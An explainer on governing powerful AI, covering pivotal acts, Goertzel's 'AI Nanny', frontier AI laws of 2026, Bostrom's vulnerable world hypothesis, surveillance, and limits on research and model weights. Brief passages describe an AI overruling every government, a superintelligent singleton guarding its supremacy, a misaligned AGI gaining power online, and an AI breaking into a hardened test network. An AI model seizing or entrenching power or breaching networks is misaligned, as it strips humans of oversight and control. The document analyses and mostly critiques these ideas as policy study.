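If governments can't agree, the first developer to build a powerful AI might use it to stop all the others. Yudkowsky calls this a *pivotal act* and gives the example of destroying the world's advanced chips. The developer would not need anyone's consent, so holdouts could not block the act by refusing to agree.

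Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in a 2022 essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, that planning such an act is dangerous. If a company intends to shut down every other project by force, its competitors and their governments have reason to treat it as a threat long before it can carry out the plan. They may race harder, keep their own work secret or attack first. The company may also find it harder to cooperate with regulators or keep the trust of its own staff. Critch thinks many institutions acting together could end the danger instead. For example, developers could help show governments why they should regulate AI.

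A government project would have the same problem. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has recommended an American "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites could easily observe such a facility and that China would respond if the United States tried to monopolize power.

Critch's objection seems right as long as others can detect the plan and respond. It is weaker if a developer gets so far ahead that nobody can, though a mistake in that developer's AI could still be fatal. Yudkowsky's institute produced the draft treaty, which suggests that some of the people most worried about superintelligence see more hope in governments than in a pivotal act, though it doesn't prove that the pivotal act was a bad idea.

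Ben Goertzel proposed a gentler version in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control many robots, and stop people from developing more dangerous technology until they understood it better. Its designers would make it reluctant to change its own goals and require it to hand over power within 200 years.

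The AI Nanny could detect and stop violations much faster than a council of diplomats. But somebody would have to align it first, and it would need enough power to overrule every government. If people could build an AI that reliably gave up control of the world on schedule, they would already have solved much of the problem the Nanny was supposed to give them time to work on.

An enforcer that could stop everyone indefinitely would be close to what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton solves the holdout problem by definition, since nobody can successfully defy it. But the definition doesn't cover how a singleton would form or whether it would treat people well.

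### Who is outside the rules of 2026

Existing rules are far more modest. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

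New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it aligns some key definitions with California's and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. IRMI, which publishes guidance for insurers, says the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That threshold is a hundred times the training limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty.

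New York's legislators first used spending on computing to define which developers the law would cover. Loring (2026) explains in *New York's RAISE Act* that they agreed to replace this test with the $500 million revenue requirement. Revenue is easy to check, and the change protects small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and trained a frontier model would still count as small if it sold nothing.

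Illinois goes further in requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor may find problems that a company would not publish about itself, but the audits don't cover smaller developers.

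The European Union's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and it places extra duties on providers of the most powerful models. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory that uses its model only internally. Lee reports that China has also released a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which emphasises risk management and controllable AI.

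The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is international but weak. Six countries and ten companies signed it in November 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

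| Rule | Main coverage | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers, from the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations with a link to New York | Models below the threshold or with no link to the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Smaller developers |
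| EU AI Act | General-purpose models offered in the EU | Exclusively military and national security uses |
| China's 2023 measures | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | AI not offered to that public |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies that signed | The United States, China, Google, Meta and all other non-signatories |

Together, these rules still leave gaps, because they overlap on the same large companies. OpenAI can be subject to most of them at once. A secret military project, or a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights without doing business in America or Europe, may be subject to none. The three American state laws are useful for finding out what large developers are doing, but none of them bans a type of AI, and they were not designed to solve the holdout problem.

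### Demands for wider rules

Many people want stricter rules. Scher and colleagues report that in October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Its supporters include Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, according to Miotti. He also counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have backed ControlAI's campaign, warning about superintelligence and calling for binding limits. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bills to prohibit superintelligence.

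A national ban in the United States would be valuable because several of the leading developers are based there. A British ban would bind far fewer of them, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Neither ban could stop a developer in China.

World leaders have called for international rules too. On 23 November 2026, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks, according to Burnham's office. The compact could include the United States and China, the two most important absentees from the Paris Call, because both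 belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus and can't force its members to do anything.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed a more practical plan, in which an international body would certify countries instead of individual companies. Countries could then refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to any country without a certificate. Robert Trager, a political scientist, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in December (Trager, 2026) that he sees little hope of a binding American-Chinese treaty on the pace of AI at the moment, but thinks governments could set up such a certifying body within months.

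The model for imposing AI rules on everyone is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration, not a treaty. It checks whether each country's laws and regulators do their job, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts the countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks then often stop doing business in blacklisted countries, because a mistake could cost them billions in fines. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

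An AI body could work much the same way. Its standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require outside testing, and allow AI to develop the next generation of AI only under strict supervision. Members could refuse to buy AI from countries that didn't meet the standards and refuse to sell them what they need. For example, the Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines, Germany its optical equipment, and South Korea its memory chips.

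This plan partly reverses the holdout problem. In the 100-country example, the last country to sign has the most leverage, because the others get nothing without it. In Trager's scheme, members benefit from one another's safety rules and trade even if some countries stay out. Each new member also makes staying out more expensive, because the countries still outside have fewer trading partners, and the last one outside has the fewest.

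However, this works best against countries that need the others more than the others need them. The FATF can isolate North Korea with little harm to its own members. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country. An AI body would find it much harder to isolate the United States, whose models and chips the other members want, or China, whose open-weight models anyone can download for free. Trager expects both countries to join, especially if their trading partners do. This is plausible if the standards are mild, since neither wants terrorists to have AI that can design a virus. It is much less plausible if the standards would stop either country from building a more powerful AI than its rival.

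A stricter rule could be enforced through the chip supply chain. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models for about ten years and make "inference-only" chips instead. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that these chips could run existing models efficiently but would be impractical for training new ones. The few companies and governments that control advanced chipmaking would be the first to enforce the rule, and most other countries would not have to do anything. But the United States and its allies could not easily impose the rule on Chinese factories, and millions of chips that can train models already exist.

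Trade penalties also don't work against a project that a government hides. The FATF's method shows whether a country has passed good laws and generally enforces them, which is useful for regulating companies. It shows much less about a military laboratory that the government has exempted from those laws. And if a government believes that superintelligence would let it dominate everyone else, it may be willing to accept a few years of lost trade.

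## Would enforcement mean watching everyone?

A treaty binds governments, but each government has to enforce it on the people in its own territory. How closely it has to watch them depends on how much harm one person could do. If one person could end civilisation from home, police would have to stop that person beforehand, and they could hardly do so without monitoring what people do at home. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known version of this argument.

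### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. If somebody does, people can't un-invent it.

His main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. Other physicists would have made the same discovery, and he would have had to explain it to persuade them to keep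 quiet.

A government could close every physics department, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Even if it confiscated glass and batteries, bits of glass would lie around for years. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, many cities burn and the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance by police and paid informants. In the pessimistic one, law and order break down completely.

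The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, more than a hundred times the ten million deaths that Sotala and Yampolskiy count as catastrophic.

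The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have diverse motives: many act largely out of self-interest, and a few (the apocalyptic residual) would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

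A technology could make such a world vulnerable in four ways:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people cause the disaster by accident | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
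| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A Cold War in which whoever strikes first is safe | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |

AI could create more than one type of vulnerability. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. But a downloadable model that let anyone make a pandemic virus would create a Type 1 vulnerability. Governments need agreements and inspectors to stop a race, but they can't stop lone individuals without knowing what individuals are doing.

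Bostrom considers two other general remedies and finds them inadequate. Stopping technological development would require ending nearly all inventive activity and would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours holding back a few lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. Changing people's motives would have to reach almost the whole apocalyptic residual, since even halving it might barely reduce the risk. He concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world requires both preventive policing and global governance. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to police its citizens would endanger everybody, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy.

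### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need to see them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways people could use such a system.

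He writes that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When the paper appeared in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people:

7.7 billion × $140 ≈ $1.08 trillion

World GDP was then about $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost about 1.2 per cent of it. The claim is true if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, because GDP was then roughly $135 trillion and the cost would have been 0.8 per cent. The world economy has grown since, so $140 a head would now be about 1 per cent of GDP or less on either measure.

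Bostrom assumes the $140 price rather than estimating it. The actual cost would depend heavily on how often the AI raised false alarms. If an officer needed five minutes to check each one, one false alarm per person per year would require about 230,000 officers on duty each day, which is affordable. One per person per day would require about 85 million.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the chance it is true is a reason for more surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. This is a narrower claim than the call to build the Panopticon that critics often read into the paper. He doesn't say whether more surveillance and global governance would be good overall, and he says almost nothing about their dangers because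 he thinks people already know them well.

He also doesn't think every vulnerability calls for ubiquitous surveillance, though it is central to Type 1. For something like severe global warming, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. For Type 2a, better surveillance at home might make things worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. An AI race between great powers would therefore give governments little reason to put their citizens under surveillance.

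### Is the world vulnerable in this way?

Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that futurists should look for new benefits of stronger governance, but wanted them to look just as hard for new dangers. He also worried that extreme cases make bad law, because it is hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against those that call for less.

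On the facts, Hanson objected that nobody had shown him data in which small groups become steadily more destructive. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues, found from an index of weapon lethality that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

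This is good evidence against a gradual trend, but weak evidence against a sudden discovery. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, the graph would have been flat until the week somebody published the method. Hacking also now shows some sign of a trend, since an AI can break into AISI's hardened test network for $168. So far, though, the harm has grown much more slowly than the ability to cause it.

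It is also doubtful that many people want mass destruction. Most terrorists have goals, such as gaining territory or freeing prisoners, that killing everyone would not achieve. Governments can deter some of these groups and negotiate with others. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and often not very competent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

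Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If the true figure were one in a billion, there would be about eight. Eight people with nuclear bombs could do terrible damage without ending civilisation, so a lower figure greatly weakens the easy nukes example. It matters much less for a virus that could kill billions, because one person would be enough. AI might also give such people the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

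Defenders of free scientific progress argue that new technology is the best protection. Vaccines, masks or stronger immune systems could make an engineered virus harmless without surveillance, and faster progress would deliver them sooner. Suppose a dangerous invention has a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster each year until a defence exists. If the defence takes ten years, the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent. Doubling the speed of all research would cut the wait to five years and the chance of disaster to about 23 per cent.

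But faster research does little to speed up the manufacture and delivery of billions of vaccine doses, and faster progress could also bring the next danger sooner. A Type 1 vulnerability exists only if the available defences aren't good enough, so this argument is a reason to doubt that such vulnerabilities are common, but it doesn't provide a way to deal with one.

The same critics point out that a government able to prevent disasters may not use its power for that. Many governments know that their farm subsidies are wasteful and pay them anyway, because farmers are well organised. A surveillance agency might likewise spend its time on whatever its most powerful supporters cared about. Bostrom's conclusion is about which powers a state would need, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the state to use them well.

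### What policing leaves out

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who proposes two additions to Bostrom's remedies, objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance only deals with a dangerous technology once it is in sight. He would rather have researchers map possible technologies in advance, showing which discoveries lead to which others, so that people could recognize the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. He argues that a good mechanic can similarly repair a car with thousands of parts by knowing roughly how they fit together.

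Researchers have made maps like this for single industries, such as aerospace, but nobody has a plan of all future inventions the way a designer has a plan of a finished car. A good map of dangerous technologies would also be very useful to a terrorist. Partial maps, such as one of the biological techniques that would make a pandemic easier to cause, still seem worth making as long as their makers are careful about who sees them.

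Ćirković's other proposal is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He argues that totalitarianism creates many of them. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, for example, the scientist Ye Wenjie watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Heavy surveillance could therefore radicalise people, which would seem to justify heavier surveillance.

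Suppose there are 8,000 dangerous people and surveillance stops 99 per cent of them, so 80 get through. If the surveillance itself raises the number of dangerous people tenfold, to 80,000, then 800 get through. That is still far fewer than 8,000, but it could easily be enough for a disaster. A character in a novel isn't evidence of how often surveillance makes people dangerous, and Ćirković offers no figures. The warning is still reasonable, because a policy that has to stop almost every dangerous person is more likely to fail if it creates more of them.

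### What surveillance does to everyone else

Nearly all the people under a universal surveillance system would be innocent. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help despots put down rebellions and help an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody. People might become bland and cautious if they thought everything they did was recorded. He adds that the system might also do a lot of good, since many kinds of crime would nearly disappear and people might trust strangers more.

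Some evidence suggests that surveillance makes people cautious. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013. Views dropped immediately, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Reading these articles is legal, and most of the people who stopped were presumably curious readers rather than terrorists. Changes in the news could explain part of the drop, and page views don't show what anyone thought or said. But these readers had only learned that somebody might be watching them, whereas a camera worn around the neck would remind people of it constantly.

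Evidence from East Germany points against Bostrom's hope about trust. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared counties with more and fewer informers for the Stasi, the secret police. In counties that had had more informers, people still trusted one another less many years after the Stasi was gone, and the local economy did worse. The informers were often friends and colleagues, so surveillance by machine might do less damage to friendships, but it would also cover many more people.

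Surveillance especially threatens dissent because dissent usually begins in private. People try out an unpopular idea on a friend before they defend it in public, and small groups with good reason to hide once held some ideas that most people now accept, such as that homosexuality should be legal. Bostrom's argument supports stopping only things that nearly everyone condemns, such as mass murder. But cameras that can recognise somebody building a bomb can also recognise somebody printing leaflets, and the government would decide which to look for.

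### Watching chips or watching people

How many people governments would have to watch depends mainly on whether they can control dangerous AI systems by monitoring machines. At present they mostly can, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can track those chips without knowing what anyone reads or says at home. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, some AI researchers would face questioning and informants would receive rewards, but most people would be left alone.

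This is much closer to real nuclear weapons, which governments can control partly by monitoring uranium, than to easy nukes, whose ingredients were in every house. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly wrote in 2015 that the need for extreme surveillance depends on how easily somebody could develop AGI in secret, and that much less elaborate monitoring might detect the large investments behind advanced research.

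How long this lasts depends on whether the danger comes from training a model or from running one. Training should remain visible for some time. A single H100 running for a year at half its full speed, with 8-bit numbers, performs about 3 × 10^22 operations. Training a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need about 3,200 times as many. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor of three every year, then in a little over seven years one chip could train an equally capable model in a year. If they cut it by a factor of only 1.6 a year, reaching that point would take about 17 years. To prevent such training after that, inspectors would have to look for single chips, which people can keep under a desk.

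Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The largest open-weight models need dozens of chips, but open models that fit on a home computer are only about a year behind the frontier. If a developer publishes the weights of a small model with a dangerous skill, nobody can find its users by counting chips.

| What the dangerous use requires | What governments have to watch | What this means for ordinary people |
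|---|---|---|
| Thousands of chips | Chip factories and large data centres | Almost nothing |
| Dozens of chips | Data centres and what their customers do there | Somebody may scan what they ask an AI |
| One ordinary computer | The materials needed to do harm or, if there are none to watch, the people themselves | Possibly surveillance at home |

The middle row already involves some loss of privacy. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, so a government that scanned every request could learn a lot about them. It could learn less by having the data centre's own software look only for a few kinds of request, such as help with making a virus. But people could avoid even this limited scanning by running a weaker model at home.

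If dangerous AI does run on ordinary computers, one alternative to watching everyone is to control the materials and equipment needed to make a virus. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everybody, so that nobody needed their own synthesis machine, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. These measures would affect thousands of biologists rather than billions of people. They would work less well against a biologist who already had access to the necessary materials and equipment.

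The argument for watching individuals is strong only if the AI runs on ordinary hardware, a single use could be catastrophic, and authorities could not monitor any other step leading to the harm. A cyberattack that could kill millions might meet all three conditions, though engineers can protect power stations and hospitals directly. So might a misaligned AGI that could run on a laptop and use the internet to gain power. Encryption would prevent the police from seeing what such a laptop was doing, unless they could see the screen. The cameras in Bostrom's Panopticon would show them the screen without their having to break the encryption.

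People who care about privacy have a reason to support control of chips and of the most dangerous model weights while that can still work. A limit on large training runs heavily burdens a few companies, but if it keeps a dangerous model from reaching every home, it may also prevent a later demand to search those homes. This reason is weaker if the limit would only delay such a model by a few years, unless people use those years to build defences.

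### Seeing only what is necessary

Some surveillance could reveal much less than it does now. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that let the right people learn a particular fact and use it only as agreed. For example, a sniffer dog can show that a bag contains no bomb without revealing what else is in it.

They divide the task into five parts, which are easiest to see in the case of a data centre. Suppose inspectors want to know whether a company has trained a model above the legal limit:

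- *Input privacy* means that they can check this without seeing the company's code or data.
- *Output privacy* means that they can't work out those secrets from the answer.
- *Input verification* means that they know the records came from the real chips.
- *Output verification* means that they can confirm that the software did the calculation correctly.
- *Flow governance* settles who can change the rules, for instance by requiring both the company and the inspectors to agree.

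Cryptography can already make it possible to analyze some data without seeing all of it. With one method, police can find the numbers of phones that were near several crime scenes without seeing the numbers of everyone else who passed by. Other methods let a computer process data without decrypting it, although they can require much more computing power.

Trask and colleagues also explain why ordinary oversight reveals too much. Once somebody has a copy of information, little can physically stop them from misusing it. Useful facts also come bundled with others. For example, a driver who shows a licence to prove their age also reveals their address. A trusted overseer can limit both problems, but then somebody has to oversee that person or institution too. Trask and colleagues think better tools can greatly reduce these problems but don't expect any single technology to solve them all.

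Structured transparency works much better for monitoring chips than for monitoring people. Whether a training run passed 10^24 FLOP is a narrow question with a definite answer. Deciding whether somebody is planning mass murder is a broader and less certain judgement, for which an AI would have to interpret conversations, friendships and shopping. It would have to watch everything to decide, even if it reported only "yes" or "no" to the police. Its mistakes could also do great harm. Bostrom mentions the possibility of locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At 1 per cent, a government would imprison 99 innocent people for every real attacker.

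Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Mark Walker's proposal that cameras automatically remove private details and keep only signs of danger, because people would sabotage a system that intruded too much. They doubt this can work, since researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. They are more hopeful about Carl Shulman's idea of an AI inspector that could see a country's secrets but report only treaty violations. Both sides would have to trust that AI, so it couldn't help with the first treaty unless somebody had already solved much of the alignment problem.

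A different safeguard is to let citizens watch the authorities. Steve Mann, an inventor of wearable computers, calls this *sousveillance*, or watching from below. The writer David Brin expects a "transparent society" in which privacy shrinks for everybody and institutions have to adapt. Phone videos have exposed police violence that officers had denied. But sousveillance works less well against an agency that operates in secret, and a citizen who records an abuse still needs a court or newspaper that is free to act on it. Bostrom suggests giving citizens a formal role. A hundred randomly chosen people could watch an anonymized version of each suspicious video, and the authorities would see the original only if at least ten of them agreed.

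### Building the system early

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that the public would support far-reaching surveillance because of AGI risk alone. They expected governments to use such surveillance against AGI only if it already existed for other reasons. People worry more about AI now than in 2015, but the recent campaigns for control mostly ask for limits on companies. None of the proposals in the previous two sections would put cameras in people's homes.

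Bostrom warns that waiting for public support could be fatal. A Panopticon would take many years to build, but a blogger might explain tomorrow how anyone could cause mass destruction, leaving governments only hours or days to act. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He adds that building it carefully in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if it kept frightened politicians from starting a worse project in a crisis.

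He also quotes the best-known warning against doing this. In a June 2013 post, Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered two writers who had defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Sanchez imagined cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the system "would be difficult to dismantle" and too powerful if it fell into the wrong hands. Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) called the post the most cogent analysis of the surveillance debate its writer had read.

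Sanchez's warning seems right about cameras in homes. Even if they were installed switched off, a single bad government would be enough to turn them on. If the system also made that government impossible to remove, the mistake might be permanent. Bostrom accepts that building the system would involve this kind of risk, but thinks it might be worth taking to avoid the devastation of civilisation.

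For AI, governments don't yet have to make that choice. A register of large chip clusters is much less useful to a tyrant than a camera in every home, although a government could misuse it to deny computing power to its critics. Governments also have much longer to respond than Bostrom's hours or days, because a capability takes a year or so to reach home computers after it first appears in a closed model. That is too short to build a Panopticon, but long enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders or persuade a developer not to publish a model's weights. This works only if somebody tests the closed model for dangerous abilities and governments act on the result.

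## Would it restrict speech, research and open software?

A limit on chips leaves people free to say what they like, but a ban on research does not. Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues "restricts only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". It lists four kinds of restricted research:

- "Improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems", if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required"
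- "Distributed or decentralized training methods" that would make superintelligence possible outside monitored sites, or methods meant to evade the treaty's compute limits
- "Advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components"
- "Design of more performant or more efficient AI chips"

Officials would class each restricted activity as either controlled (legal but monitored) or prohibited. Countries could not help anyone with prohibited research, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing". Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to train a language model with a tenth of the usual compute. If officials had prohibited such work, the student could not legally publish the method, teach it or post the code. A student who used existing methods to read X-rays could continue that work.

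The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Each country would set its own penalties. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

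This ban is much narrower than a ban on AI research, but it's unclear exactly what it covers. A better way to train a model that finds tumours might also work for general-purpose models, and officials could change the rules later. Researchers who can't tell whether an idea is legal will often drop it, so the ban would probably discourage some research that it permits.

### Secret knowledge

Most of the relevant court cases are American. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, which means stopping people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. A treaty would not remove these limits, because American courts put the Constitution above treaties.

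In 1971 the US government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making or using atomic weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless the government releases it. This "born secret" rule applies even to people who have never seen a government document.

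A court has directly considered the rule only once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. A district judge blocked publication, reasoning that information destructive enough could end the right to life and, with it, the right to speak. About six months later, another newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional.

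*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis, concludes that a similar rule for AI research would be a prior restraint, which the government would need hard evidence to defend. That evidence would be harder to provide than it was for the hydrogen bomb in 1979, because the bomb's effects were already known and nobody has seen a superintelligence destroy anything. The conclusion is a significant concession, because Scher also helped write the draft treaty.

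The evidence that AI can be dangerous is stronger now than in 2025, but it may not be enough to let the government block publication of AI research. Any damage from publishing a more efficient training method would be neither direct nor immediate, because somebody would first have to read about it, gather the chips, train a model and then misuse it or lose control of it. The government would have a much better case for blocking publication of the design of a pandemic virus.

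Scientists can also keep secrets voluntarily, which raises no First Amendment problem. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard held back several papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. As Mark and Scher recount, one of these showed that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it.

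Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December 2026 when they withheld their methods for attacking cryptography. But this works only while everyone who makes the discovery agrees to keep quiet, because any one of them can publish it.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has already tried to control powerful software. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their messages.

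Companies could easily get permission to export encryption only if it was weak, typically with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and a computer testing a billion a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. The same computer would need about 10^22 years to try all possible 128-bit keys.

The government also proposed building "backdoors" into encryption so it could always read private messages. It opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released encryption software, but never charged him. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with encryption code.

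Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both, and Bernstein sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that Snuffle's source code was protected speech. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and cryptographers use it to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges did not extend this protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

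This ruling has no legal force. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government settled first, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which set a firmer precedent, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges weighing the government's reasons for regulating encryption code should consider what the code can do. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

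By then the government had relaxed most of the controls. The lawsuits were one reason, but commercial pressure was probably at least as important. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and online shops and banks needed it. The weak versions made for export did harm long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption and then break it.

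AI research resembles encryption in some ways. A training method can fit in a short paper, so it is easy to copy, and foreign researchers may discover it independently. It also hurts defenders when governments keep knowledge from them.

But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and it made most people safer when it spread. An AI that can design a virus could help one person kill millions. Wrongly permitting such an AI could do far more harm than wrongly permitting strong encryption, which would mean the police lose some wiretaps.

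Model weights also differ from encryption code in how hard they are to produce. A student could write Snuffle alone, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which gives governments a chance to act before the weights are published. This difference mostly disappears after publication. The history of encryption is therefore a better argument against banning research than against controlling the release of weights.

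### Are model weights speech?

American courts seem more likely to allow limits on publishing model weights than on publishing research. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, because engineers write and discuss the algorithms.

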